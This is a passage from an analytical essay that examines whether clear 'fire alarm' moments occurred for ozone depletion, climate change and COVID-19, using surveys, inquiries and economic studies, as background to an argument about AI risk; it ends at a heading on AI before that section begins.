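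On 22 February, three senators asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 24 March he told them that DuPont would phase out production entirely, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The 1975 promise set a rough danger threshold, but it named no measurable level and left DuPont to judge when the threat was significant enough.

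Heckert said the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the important choice in 1986, when it publicly supported international limits. That June its scientists calculated that growing production would deplete the ozone layer under almost any assumptions. Its managers also expected strict American rules if they did nothing. An executive at the British producer ICI was not surprised by the 1988 announcement, because the industry already knew that CFCs would have to go.

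Even so, March 1988 comes closest to a fire alarm moment in the ozone case. Two more American producers soon announced they would leave the business, and 15 makers of foam food packaging promised to give up CFCs by the end of the year. For the first time in 14 years, Rowland was suddenly swamped with requests to speak. "They won't admit it but this means some kind of ban has been lifted," he said. But a television reporter who had booked him for a discussion on 24 March dropped him after DuPont complained about the balance of the panel.

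This alarm came after governments had signed a treaty, so it strengthened a response that had already begun. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund to help poorer countries with the cost.

| Question | The public | The negotiators | The industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | None for the shift of the 1970s; pictures of the hole revived concern from late 1985 | The discovery of May 1985, though its effect is disputed; the findings of March 1988 | The findings of March 1988, though DuPont had changed course in 1986 |
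| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | Many American shoppers by 1975; fewer in Europe | American, Canadian and Nordic officials first; the European Community later | DuPont's managers first, then other producers and users |
| Did people know that others agreed? | Probably, from press coverage, product labels and changes in the shops | Yes, from joint scientific assessments and the talks | Yes, from public announcements |
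| Did they agree on what to do? | Largely, on avoiding CFC sprays | A 50 per cent cut in 1987; a full phase-out in 1990 | On limits, then a phase-out, but not on how fast |
| How much had been done before? | Scientific warnings and press coverage | National bans on sprays and the Vienna Convention | The switch to other propellants and early research on substitutes |

### Explanations that need no alarm

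Ozone depletion was an unusually convenient problem. CFC sprays were easy to replace with sticks, pumps or sprays that used other propellants. The CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace, and Solomon calls it an urban myth that the companies had substitutes ready. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, DuPont still thought in March 1988 that alternatives for key uses were at least five years away. Its chemists had identified candidates by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive. Buyers had no reason to pay five or ten times as much while CFCs remained legal.

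A treaty would create the missing market, and DuPont expected to do well in it. The company also had little to lose, because the fall in demand for aerosols had left American producers with spare capacity and thin profits since the 1970s. Shoppers who stopped buying aerosol sprays in 1975 had therefore weakened DuPont's reasons for resisting a treaty in 1986. Solomon doubts that anything would have happened on ozone without those shoppers.

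There were also few producers to persuade, about a dozen in the world and five in the United States. The harm was easy to grasp because people who knew nothing about the stratosphere already feared cancer, and Solomon thinks a small added risk of cancer does not feel small to the person facing it.

Americans acted first because scientists, campaigners, journalists and legislators had spent several years arguing about the danger in public. These conditions made it easy to act, but they do not explain the timing, because Europe shared them. Europeans also feared cancer, their shops could have sold the same stick deodorants, and their CFC industry was just as concentrated. Yet most European governments rejected the American approach to aerosols, and European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. The American case is much closer to the escalating discussion Grace describes than to a wait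 for an alarm.

The same convenience limits how much the case supports her. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, a success that governments have not repeated with carbon dioxide. But in the early 1980s governments had let production rise because their best estimates were reassuring and wrong. The ozone then collapsed over a continent with hardly any inhabitants, and it recovered at the end of each spring, so people could study the damage and strengthen the treaty before the worst of it reached them.

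## Climate change: many alarms and a divided public

Climate change has had many possible alarms, including a scientific report in 1979, a Senate hearing in 1988, a film in 2006, a United Nations report and a wave of school strikes in 2018 and 2019, and many heatwaves and fires. Each drew attention, but global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Climate change is also the case where researchers have most directly measured what people think others believe.

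### The price of sounding alarmed

In July 1977 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, wrote to the president that climate change was a real and urgent threat that could bring catastrophic changes to farming, markets and migration. He recommended a policy that was "neither complacent nor panicky", which in practice meant paying for more research. Henderson shows that Press was borrowing the language officials had used to manage fear of nuclear war. Senior figures at the National Academy of Sciences compared the danger to a yellow traffic light.

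Scientists who went further in public annoyed older colleagues. In 1976 the young climate modeller Stephen Schneider published *The Genesis Strategy*, a popular book on climate dangers, and appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*. The Irish Examiner's *Sixty years of climate change warnings* describes a scathing review of the book by Helmut Landsberg, a former head of climatology at the US Weather Bureau. Landsberg thought scientists should brief politicians privately and sort out the uncertainties first. He suggested that Schneider go to fewer meetings and join a library. In Britain, John Mason, the head of the Met Office, called concern about climate change a "bandwagon". Schneider had nevertheless presented himself as a moderate, taking care to distance himself from the "prophets of doom".

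Henderson (2014), in *Raising the Alarm*, a dissertation on these disputes, finds that leading scientists complained that colleagues who spoke out used their scientific credentials to push their own political values, and that they were emotional and ignored uncertainties. Henderson considers the second complaint more serious. He writes that scientists are often unwilling to raise a public alarm because they fear losing authority and standing among their peers.

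This supports the fear shame hypothesis, although the penalty fell on public alarm more than on worry itself, since Press could tell the president that the threat was urgent without apparent embarrassment. The moderates also had reasons besides decorum, because climate models were new and some scientists in the early 1970s were warning of cooling. But when the respectable position has to lie between complacency and panic, people find it hard to say that a danger is very large, even if the evidence suggests that it is.

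The 1979 report was a test of this. Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, found a paragraph about the greenhouse effect in a government document on coal. He and the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald took the matter to Press, who asked the meteorologist Jule Charney to check the science. Charney's group concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The estimate was alarming and came from respected scientists, but it led mainly to another study. The Academy's next committee reported in October 1983, after the Reagan White House had made clear that it did not want "wolf-crying". The committee's scientists thought warming was a major problem, but economists wrote the opening and closing chapters, and the introduction advised "caution, not panic". The *Wall Street Journal* told its readers that they could cope with the warming.

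### Hansen's testimony

On 23 June 1988, during a summer of heat and drought, James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the warming of the planet was not a natural variation. The *New York Times* put his testimony on its front page. The testimony's effect on public opinion is hard to establish, because Gallup only began regularly asking people how much they worried about global warming in 1989.

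Governments moved quickly at first. Later in 1988 two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments. In 1989 delegates from more than 60 countries met in the Netherlands to discuss a binding treaty. The journalist Nathaniel Rich argues in *Losing Earth*, his history of the preceding decade, that the major powers came within several signatures of endorsing one. The United States declined to lead, and the treaty was not endorsed.

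Many politicians in Washington already felt able to voice worry about climate change when Hansen's hearing put it on the front page. Scientists from 50 nations had agreed in 1979 that action was urgently necessary. In 1981 an official in Reagan's administration told industry executives that no concern was more conservative than protecting the globe. Several Republican senators called for far-reaching climate policy during the 1980s, as George H. W. Bush did in his 1988 campaign.

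The testimony may also have alerted the fossil fuel companies, which stood to lose if people heeded it. Exxon had spent about $1 million a year on carbon dioxide research, and Rich credits both Exxon and Shell with good-faith efforts to understand the problem. He says the industry's organised campaign to confuse the public began at the end of 1989, about eighteen months after the testimony. Oil executives set aside money for a lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, and similar groups publicised any scientist who doubted the danger.

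### Why carbon was harder than CFCs

The Montreal Protocol was nine months old when Hansen testified, and diplomats used it as a model for climate treaties. They agreed a general convention in 1992 and added binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required industrialised countries to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below their 1990 level by 2012. The social scientists Steve Rayner and Gwyn Prins later criticised Kyoto as quickly borrowed from treaties on ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons. An essay in the magazine Asterisk develops their point. CFCs were made in small quantities and manufacturers could often replace them, while coal, oil and gas supplied about 90 per cent of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87 per cent. The world produced about 9 billion tons of coal in 2024, several thousand times the weight of all the ozone-depleting substances it made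 in 1986.

Rich's view is nearly the opposite. He writes that almost nothing stood in the way of action in the 1980s, and that a proposal to freeze emissions and then cut them by a fifth by 2005 would have kept warming below 1.5°C. He may be right about the temperature, but he assumes governments would have kept their promise. Many governments signed Kyoto, and global emissions kept rising. A treaty in 1989 would have faced the same difficulty with less renewable technology available.

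We can therefore learn little from the two treaties about whether governments had a clearer alarm for ozone. American shoppers could respond to the ozone danger by switching deodorants. Coal had no equally easy substitute, so people who agreed about the danger could still disagree over who should pay.

### A film, a deadline and the weather

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about former vice-president Al Gore's climate lectures, came out in 2006. Gallup found that 26 per cent of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in 2004, 41 per cent in 2007 and 28 per cent in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. Press coverage followed a similar curve. The sociologist Robert Brulle, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), said that coverage peaked in 2007 and 2008 and had since fallen back to about its 2002 level.

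The film, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and a major IPCC report in 2007 may all have contributed to the rise. Nearly all of the gain disappeared within three years, even though evidence of warming kept accumulating. This fits poorly with Grace's expectation that concern grows as evidence does.

In October 2018 the IPCC reported on what it would take to keep warming to 1.5°C, a goal that governments had added to the Paris Agreement in 2015. The *Guardian* told readers that the world had twelve years to limit a climate catastrophe. The report had identified 2030 as the approximate deadline for meeting the goal, but climate damage does not suddenly jump at 1.5°C. The essay in *Asterisk*, which is critical of the climate movement, concedes that the number worked for a while because it gave people a common point to organise around. Campaigners adopted it, and President Biden cited it in 2021, the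 year before Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy. Like a danger threshold for AI, the goal had influence because people agreed to treat it as important. That agreement did not hold, and in 2025 a new Congress cut back many of the subsidies and President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement for a second time.

The Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began the school strikes alone in August 2018, and by September 2019 they had brought millions of people onto the streets. A march is a good way to create common knowledge, since everyone in it can see the others. But surveys taken after the strikes found that people badly misjudged how many of their fellow citizens were worried, so whatever the marchers learned about one another did not reach the wider public.

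Fires and heatwaves look like natural alarms because people can feel them, but their connection to climate change is statistical, and people can describe the same result in very different ways. Researchers estimated that warming had made one Indian heatwave 30 times more likely and about one degree hotter. Both statements can be true, because a small shift in average temperature makes rare extremes much more common, but only the first sounds like an emergency. Yudkowsky expects similarly disputable signs before AGI.

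### What moves concern

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tested whether extreme weather affects American opinion. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of public concern. Because pollsters word their questions differently, the researchers tracked how the answers to each question changed over time and merged those changes. They compared the measure with five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning for and against action, and "elite cues" (signals from political leaders, such as statements and votes in Congress). They also allowed for the state of the economy.

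Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed elite cues and the economy. Scientific information reaching the public had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

The study covers only 36 quarters, and several of the influences rose and fell together. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model, a common check, none of the influences remained statistically significant. They argue that this check is misleading for data of this kind, and some statistical literature supports them, but a result that depends on such a choice is not firm. Politicians may also follow voters rather than only lead them. The finding about weather concerns the nation as a whole, so a fire or flood may still frighten the people who live through it.

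With those reservations, the study suggests why the climate alarms faded. People judge whether worry is acceptable by looking to leaders they trust, so a heatwave or a scientific paper does not settle the question. By 2010, American leaders were sending opposite signals.

### Worry as a sign of party loyalty

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found in polls from 2001 to 2010 that Democrats and Republicans moved further apart in their views of global warming. Education widened the gap, because more education went with more concern among Democrats, while among Republicans the link was weaker or reversed. If people only needed more information, education should have narrowed the gap. By 2018, Rich noted, only 42 per cent of Republicans knew that most scientists believed warming was happening.

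So worry about climate change became respectable in one part of American society while it became suspect in another. A Republican senator could safely call for climate action in 1985, but in 2010 doing so put a Republican at odds with much of the party. Among climate campaigners, it became risky to seem not worried enough. According to the *Asterisk* essay, some activists now call people "climate deniers" for supporting nuclear power or opposing the Green New Deal, a large package of climate and jobs measures. Even William Nordhaus, the economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the costs of warming, has been attacked as not ambitious enough.

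Fear shame doesn't describe either pressure well. A Republican who keeps quiet about climate change may be more afraid of looking like a Democrat than of looking cowardly. Grace saw a split into camps as a way out of paralysis, but the American record shows that once worry is associated with one side, each new warning gives the other side a reason to resist, and no single event can make worry acceptable to everyone.

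### A majority that thinks it is a minority

The public is nevertheless less divided than it looks. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to guess what share of the country was at least somewhat concerned about climate change and what share supported each of several climate policies. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year that used the same wording for the policies.

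In *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would. According to Our World in Data, the average guess was 43 per cent, and people guessed too low in every country.

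| What people had to estimate | Study | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans worried about climate change | Sparkman and colleagues | 66% | 43% |
| Americans who support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | Sparkman and colleagues | 67% | 37% |
| Americans who support wind and solar projects on public land | Sparkman and colleagues | 80% | 43% |
| Americans who support the Green New Deal | Sparkman and colleagues | 66% | 38% |
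| People willing to give 1% of their income | Andre and colleagues | 69% | 43% |

Democrats, Republicans and independents all estimated that less than half of Americans supported each policy. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 percentage points lower than Democrats', a small gap compared with how much both groups underestimated support. Even someone who assumed that all Americans thought like Republicans should have given higher estimates for the carbon tax and public land policies.

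This is the most direct evidence of pluralistic ignorance in any of the historical cases, though the gap may be smaller than it looks. *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024), a press release from the University of Bonn, states that interviewers questioned people by telephone or in person. This may encourage generous answers, since saying yes to an interviewer does not commit anyone to paying. If many of the 69 per cent would not pay, those who guessed 43 per cent were partly right about other people.

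Researchers do not know why people guess so low. One idea is that people mix with others who agree with them. That would explain why opponents of a policy underestimate its support, but supporters should then overestimate it, and they do not. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, worked out what it would take. Suppose two-thirds of people support a policy and everybody judges the country by their acquaintances. If a supporter is *h* times as likely to know any given supporter as any given opponent, the share of supporters among that person's acquaintances is

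2*h* / (2*h* + 1)

When *h* is 1, this gives the correct two-thirds. It gives 40 per cent only when *h* is one-third, which would require supporters to avoid one another and seek out opponents. Landgren and colleagues consider that unrealistic. Biased news could also produce the underestimate, but when some of them examined American television, they found coverage that was strongly favourable on some channels, strongly critical on Fox News and not clearly biased overall. People who are unsure also tend to guess closer to half, but that alone would leave the average guess above 50 per cent, and the actual average was below 50.

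Sparkman and colleagues also suggest that people's perceptions of public opinion may lag decades behind reality, especially when no new law has made the change visible. If so, the lack of new laws helps hide public support for climate action.

The answers to the five questions differ by group.

| Question | Climate scientists | American Democrats | American Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | No single one; 1979 and 1988 were steps | None that clearly lasted | None; the trend reversed |
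| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | In private by 1977, in public later | Most of the party; among activists it became expected | Prominent politicians in the 1980s, fewer later |
| Did people know that others agreed? | Increasingly, from joint assessments | They underestimated national support | They underestimated it most |
| Did they agree on what to do? | At first only on more research | Broadly on cutting emissions, less on how | No |
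| How much had been done before? | Measurements since the 1950s and a report to President Johnson in 1965 | The treaties of 1992 and 1997 | The same treaties, and early support for climate policy |

### What happens when people learn the real figure

If people hold back because they wrongly think they are in a minority, correcting that belief should help. Sparkman described to Princeton University (2022) how people support a policy, assume others do not, and conclude that little more can be done in a democracy.

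Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tested the remedy on 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants first estimated what share of people in their country believed humans were at least partly causing climate change. The average guess was too low in every country, by anywhere from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Half the participants then saw the real figure for their country.

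Seeing the figure made people who believed in human-caused climate change very slightly more willing to voice their opinion to strangers. The effect was a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the margin of error included zero. Seeing the figure did not make them more willing to change how they lived or more likely to want their government to prioritize the problem. In a follow-up in Brazil, people who had seen the real figure put the consensus in their country about 11 points higher than those who had not, which suggests that they had taken the information in.

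Some earlier experiments had found larger effects, but many gave participants invented figures, which may have overstated public support and so surprised participants more than real figures would have. The new result counts against the idea that mistaken beliefs about other people are the main obstacle to action on climate change.

This experiment only partly tests Yudkowsky's argument, because each participant read the figure alone. They had no reason to think their compatriots had seen it too, so it did not become common knowledge. In a closer test, researchers would announce the figure publicly to a whole town at once, then observe what residents said to one another and how their council voted.

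## COVID-19: from ridicule to lockdown in weeks

Worry about climate change rose and fell over decades, which makes it hard to tie to any one event. With COVID-19, people went from joking about the virus to living under lockdown in about two months, and pollsters, investors and phone companies left records of almost every week. On 23 January 2020, the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, the city of 11 million people where doctors had found the new coronavirus. By the end of March, governments in Europe and in many American states had told people to stay at home.

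| Date in 2020 | Event | Measured response |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | In an Ipsos poll on 27 and 28 January, 49% of Canadians see a threat to the world and 16% a threat to themselves and their families |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | In Gallup's poll of 3 to 16 February, 36% of Americans worry about exposure; American share prices reach a record on 19 February |
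| 25 February | An American health official tells families to prepare | Share prices fall by more than 11% that week, starting the day before she speaks |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown | Share prices fall 7.6% that day, partly because of a collapse in the oil price |
| 11 March | The WHO uses the word "pandemic"; American basketball stops | Share prices fall 9.5% the next day; in Gallup's poll of 2 to 13 March, 60% of Americans worry about exposure |

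Most of the rise in American worry came between mid-February and mid-March. Gallup had probably finished most of its March interviews by the evening of 11 March, so the rise did not all come that day.

### The alarm of 30 January

Governments deliberately created a fire alarm for disease outbreaks, the "public health emergency of international concern". It is the highest level of alert in the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement revised in 2005. Countries must report unusual outbreaks to the WHO, and a committee of experts then advises the WHO's director-general whether to declare an emergency. The committee first met over the new virus on 22 January, disagreed, and advised against a declaration. Eight days later, it advised the director-general to declare an emergency.

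By then China had confirmed 7,711 cases and 170 deaths, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020). Eighteen other countries had a total of 83 cases and no deaths. The committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and kept people apart. But it advised against any restrictions on travel or trade, and asked people to see the declaration as a gesture of support and appreciation for China. A government that seriously interfered with international traffic would have to justify the measures to WHO within 48 hours.

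Governments had not agreed beforehand how to respond to a WHO emergency declaration, and the advice that came with this one was mixed. The WHO could only declare an emergency or not, and its emergency committee asked it to consider adding a level in between. This was the sixth such declaration since 2009. The first was for a swine flu that turned out milder than many people feared, and the later ones, for polio, Ebola and Zika, had hardly changed daily life in most rich countries.

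The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the report of an inquiry that the WHO set up, calls February 2020 "a lost month". The panel says this happened because most governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while they were unsure how bad the virus would be. Fear of embarrassment may have added to the appeal of waiting, though the panel does not list it as a reason. A minister who closed the schools over a virus that then did little harm would have looked foolish, as American officials had in 1976 after vaccinating more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

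A minority of governments did act, a few before they had a confirmed case. The panel names China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam among the countries that set out to contain the virus aggressively. After SARS, a related coronavirus, spread through East and South-East Asia in 2003, several governments there had set up new agencies and chains of command. Presenting their findings at Harvard, the panel's members argued that low death tolls in the countries that acted right after the declaration showed the pandemic had been preventable (Harvard Gazette, 2021).

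That conclusion benefits from hindsight. The panel chose the 28 countries it reviewed partly for their death rates, and the successful ones differed from the rest in other ways besides acting early. Still, every government received the same declaration on the same day, and those with a plan ready made much better use of it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund that governments and charities had launched in 2017 for this kind of outbreak, acted before the declaration. It was backing vaccine candidates by 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases.

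### "There's just no comparison"

In the same weeks, journalists and doctors were telling Americans to worry about flu instead. On 25 January a Florida news site ran *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* (2020), in which an expert said of the two diseases that "there's just no comparison". KFF Health News carried what appears to be the same article, in which the vaccine specialist Paul Offit suggested renaming influenza "XZ-47 virus, or something scarier". On 3 February, Karlamangla (2020) noted in *For Americans, flu remains a bigger threat than coronavirus* that flu had killed about 10,000 Americans since October and the new virus had killed none. Mother Jones (2020) published a similar piece at the end of January and changed its headline on 26 March, adding a note that more was now known about the virus.

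Their figures were correct, but they compared a disease that was near its usual size with one that was growing exponentially. Known cases outside China rose from 83 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, doubling about every 4.7 days, although wider testing accounts for some of the increase. At that pace, a disease that kills a hundredth as many people as flu would match flu's death toll in about a month.

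These articles were also a response to existing fear. Karlamangla mentions Americans wearing masks on the subway and cancelling trips abroad, and some New York shops had sold out of surgical masks in late January. The doctors thought this fear was out of proportion and tried to correct it, with some success or at least little resistance. AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020), a February poll, found that more people were at least somewhat worried about catching flu than about catching the coronavirus. MPR News' *AP-NORC poll* (2020) described the findings as encouraging for those relying on public trust in health officials.

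As in the smoke-filled room, people looked calm about COVID-19, but some of them also had medical degrees and explained why calm was correct. Readers who believed them were not hiding any fear.

### Permission to prepare

On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who ran the respiratory disease centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States, and that the question was now less about whether than "exactly when" (CDC, 2020). The country then had 14 confirmed cases, excluding people the government had brought home. She said she had told her children over breakfast to expect significant disruption to their lives, and had called the local school superintendent to ask about closure plans.

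The briefing had much of what the WHO's declaration lacked. Messonnier told families, schools and employers what to do, using measures from guidelines that the CDC had published in 2017, when nobody could have mistaken them for panic. She also made preparing look normal by describing her own morning. When a *Washington Post* reporter remarked on the change of tone, she said that the past week's data had raised the agency's concern. She hoped people would look back and feel over-prepared. But the next day President Trump said that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero, so people who wanted to stay calm could still cite an authority.

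Two days after the briefing, Jacob Falkovich applied Latané and Darley's smoke experiment to the outbreak. He belonged to the rationalist community, a loose movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. In *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), an essay on his blog Putanumonit, he wrote that the worst thing that could happen to his readers was to be seen preparing before somebody gave them permission, and he then gave it. He pointed out that a month of dried food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100, and that most people he had spoken to refused to buy even that. He offered to be the first person to get up, and said his only advantage was caring a little less than others about looking foolish.

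The essay reached well beyond his own readers. On 2 March, Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), a post on a much larger blog, recommended it to anyone wondering why they should prepare. But the essay was not as far ahead of events as its tone suggests. The *New York Times* had reported on 2 February that the virus looked increasingly like a pandemic, and by 27 February share prices were already falling fast.

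Falkovich blamed the desire not to look weird, but part of his own evidence suggests another cause. On 17 February, Yudkowsky had asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who answered agreed that markets ought to be panicking and were not, but most then trusted the markets over their own judgment. They could have sold their shares in private, so embarrassment cannot have held them back. They treated other investors' calm as information. Falkovich did the same for a while before selling a tenth of his shares.

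His readers gave different reasons. One had assumed there was no need to worry if the markets were calm, and began stocking up after reading the essay. Another thought it was obviously correct to prepare and also "extremely likely you will look foolish in six months". A third had taken the virus less seriously because far-right websites kept discussing it. The second reader's remark is an almost pure example of fear shame, while the third reader did not want to share a belief with the far right.

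The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a fuller confession at the end of March. A friend had emailed him about the virus on 4 February, and both her parents later caught it. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, Aaronson (2020) apologised to her for having been so afraid of jeers that he failed to warn her adequately. He may have feared being accused of posing as an expert more than being accused of cowardice.

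### The evening of 11 March

The mood turned earlier in Italy than in America. On 27 February the mayor of Milan shared a video with the slogan "Milan doesn't stop". Eleven days later, as hospitals in the surrounding region filled up, the prime minister announced a national lockdown.

That same day, 9 March, the basketball player Rudy Gobert ended a press conference by touching all the reporters' microphones, as a joke about the virus. On 11 March his team learned that he had tested positive, shortly before a game was due to start, and the National Basketball Association (NBA) suspended its season that night. Within the same few hours, Trump announced restrictions on travel from Europe, and the actor Tom Hanks announced that he and his wife were infected.

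The WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic earlier in the day. Unlike the declaration of 30 January, the word had no legal force. The director-general said that it "doesn't change what countries should do", according to PAHO's *WHO characterizes COVID-19 as a pandemic* (2020), a notice from the WHO's regional office for the Americas. He complained of both the spread and "alarming levels of inaction".

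The news on the evening of 11 March moved far more people than the formal alarm had, chiefly because the evidence had changed so much. By then the WHO knew of 118,000 cases in 114 countries, and people had seen pictures of Italian hospitals. The news also had a social effect. The NBA, which was not known for timidity, gave up a great deal of money. Its fans knew that millions of others were hearing the news at the same time. Once organisers had cancelled an event, nobody risked looking frightened by staying away.

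For Americans, 11 March is therefore a good candidate for a fire alarm moment, but it came partway through a threshold cascade. Large employers in Seattle had told staff to work from home a week earlier, Austin had cancelled the South by Southwest festival on 6 March, and universities were already moving classes online. If Gobert had stayed healthy, people would probably remember some other cancellation from a few days later.

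The word "pandemic" did little by itself. After the World Health Organization used it on 11 March 2020, crowds still attended the Cheltenham horse races in Britain until 13 March, and the British government did not order a lockdown until 23 March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that many governments took concerted action only after 11 March. But by then many had widespread cases at home or hospitals that were starting to fill, so the panel's timeline cannot show how much of their response was due to the word.

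### Fear or orders?

If people stayed at home only because the law required it, lockdown would be little evidence that worry had become acceptable. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of legal orders from that of people's own choices. They used location records from about 45 million American phones to count customers' visits to 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by about 60 per cent between the first week of March and the week of 12 April, and much of the fall came before most places had issued any order.

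Officials tended to issue stay-at-home orders where the virus was spreading, and the virus would have frightened customers anyway. A simple comparison of businesses with and without an order therefore overstates the orders' effect, making them appear to have cut visits by about half. To avoid this problem, Goolsbee and Syverson compared similar businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) but on opposite sides of a county or state border. Illinois, for example, ordered people to stay at home from 20 March, about a week before Wisconsin. The Illinois town of Moline was under an order, while its neighbour Davenport, in Iowa, never was.

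Customers stayed away on both sides of these borders. The orders reduced visits by only about 7 per cent, roughly a tenth of the total fall. The estimate was almost the same whether the neighbouring area acted late or never acted. When governments later lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5 per cent. Visits fell more where local deaths were higher, and customers avoided busy shops more than quiet ones, as people would if they feared infection. An update from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports similarly modest effects of orders in two later periods.

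Goolsbee and Syverson cite another study that found a larger effect. It attributed 60 per cent of the fall in employment to state distancing policies, but could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier.

Their method could also miss part of the Illinois order's effect. If news of the order convinced people in Wisconsin that the danger was serious, visits would fall on both sides of the border, and the comparison would not count that shared fall as an effect of the order. A lockdown could thus work as an alarm for people it did not legally bind. The weekly figures begin on 1 March, so they cannot show what happened around Messonnier's briefing, and they are too coarse to isolate the evening of 11 March.

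Even so, most Americans who stopped going out did so without a legal order. This supports Grace's view that people can escalate their concern together. They did so within a few weeks, mostly once people nearby were falling ill.

### Masks and the return of embarrassment

In mid-March, agreement was already uneven across parties. In an NBC News and *Wall Street Journal* poll of 11 to 13 March, 68 per cent of Democrats worried that someone in their family might catch the virus, compared with 40 per cent of Republicans. Some of this gap reflected where people lived, because the first big American outbreaks were in Democratic cities. But *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott et al., 2020) found from phone records that people in Republican counties reduced their movements less, even after allowing for local cases and population density. As with climate change, people took their cues from trusted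 leaders who disagreed with each other.

Officials can quickly change what looks foolish, as they did with masks in the US. At the end of February the surgeon general told the public to stop buying them, partly because hospitals were short of them. Anyone who wore one then was ignoring official advice as well as looking nervous. On 3 April the CDC reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. In a survey for the CDC on 7 to 9 April, 62 per cent of adults who had left home in the past week said they had worn one, and by mid-May the figure was 76 per cent. The surveys have no baseline from before the change, and New York's hospitals were overflowing in early April, so mask-wearing can't be attributed to the advice alone.

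Trump said on the day of the new advice that he would not wear a mask himself. In a Pew Research Center survey in June, 76 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said they wore one in shops all or most of the time. Across both parties the figure was 65 per cent, yet only 44 per cent of Americans said that most people in their area did so. They may have overstated their own mask-wearing or underestimated their neighbours', as they underestimate other people's support for climate policy.

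By then people might disapprove of a shopper for wearing a mask in one town and for not wearing one in the next. Grace saw "ample judgement in both directions" and doubted that people had ever come close to universal agreement about COVID-19. As at Asilomar, a general reluctance to stand out explains pressure in both directions better than fear shame does.

| Question | United States | Italy | South Korea and Singapore |
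|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | 11 March, partway through a rise that began in February | The outbreak near Milan from 21 February, then the lockdown of 9 March | None needed in 2020; SARS in 2003 had come close to one |
| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | Most of the public in March; later more among Democrats | The north first, then the whole country | Officials and most of the public by early February |
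| Did people know that others agreed? | Yes for some weeks, from cancellations and empty streets | Yes, from the lockdown | Yes, partly because masks were visible everywhere |
| Did they agree on what to do? | On staying at home at first; not on masks or on how long | Largely, once hospitals were full | Largely, on testing, tracing and isolation |
| How much had been done before? | Travel limits, pandemic drills and early vaccine funding, but faulty test kits | A ban on flights from China and local lockdowns | New agencies, laws and plans after earlier outbreaks |

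The last column shows the closest any country came to a working alarm, which grew out of the earlier SARS outbreak. SARS killed about 800 people worldwide, few enough that governments could recover and learn from it. South Korea learned again in 2015, when MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there. China, where SARS began, learned only in part. It had a new reporting system by 2020, but in early January police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for warning colleagues that patients seemed to have SARS. He died of COVID-19 on 7 February.

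## Artificial intelligence from 2014 to mid-2026: many candidate moments

Concern about AI has been building for more than ten years, whereas most people took about two months to stop joking about COVID-19. People have called one event after another the fire alarm for AI. Machine-learning researchers, politicians and the public responded at different times, and many politicians later changed their minds again.

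### From *Superintelligence* to ChatGPT

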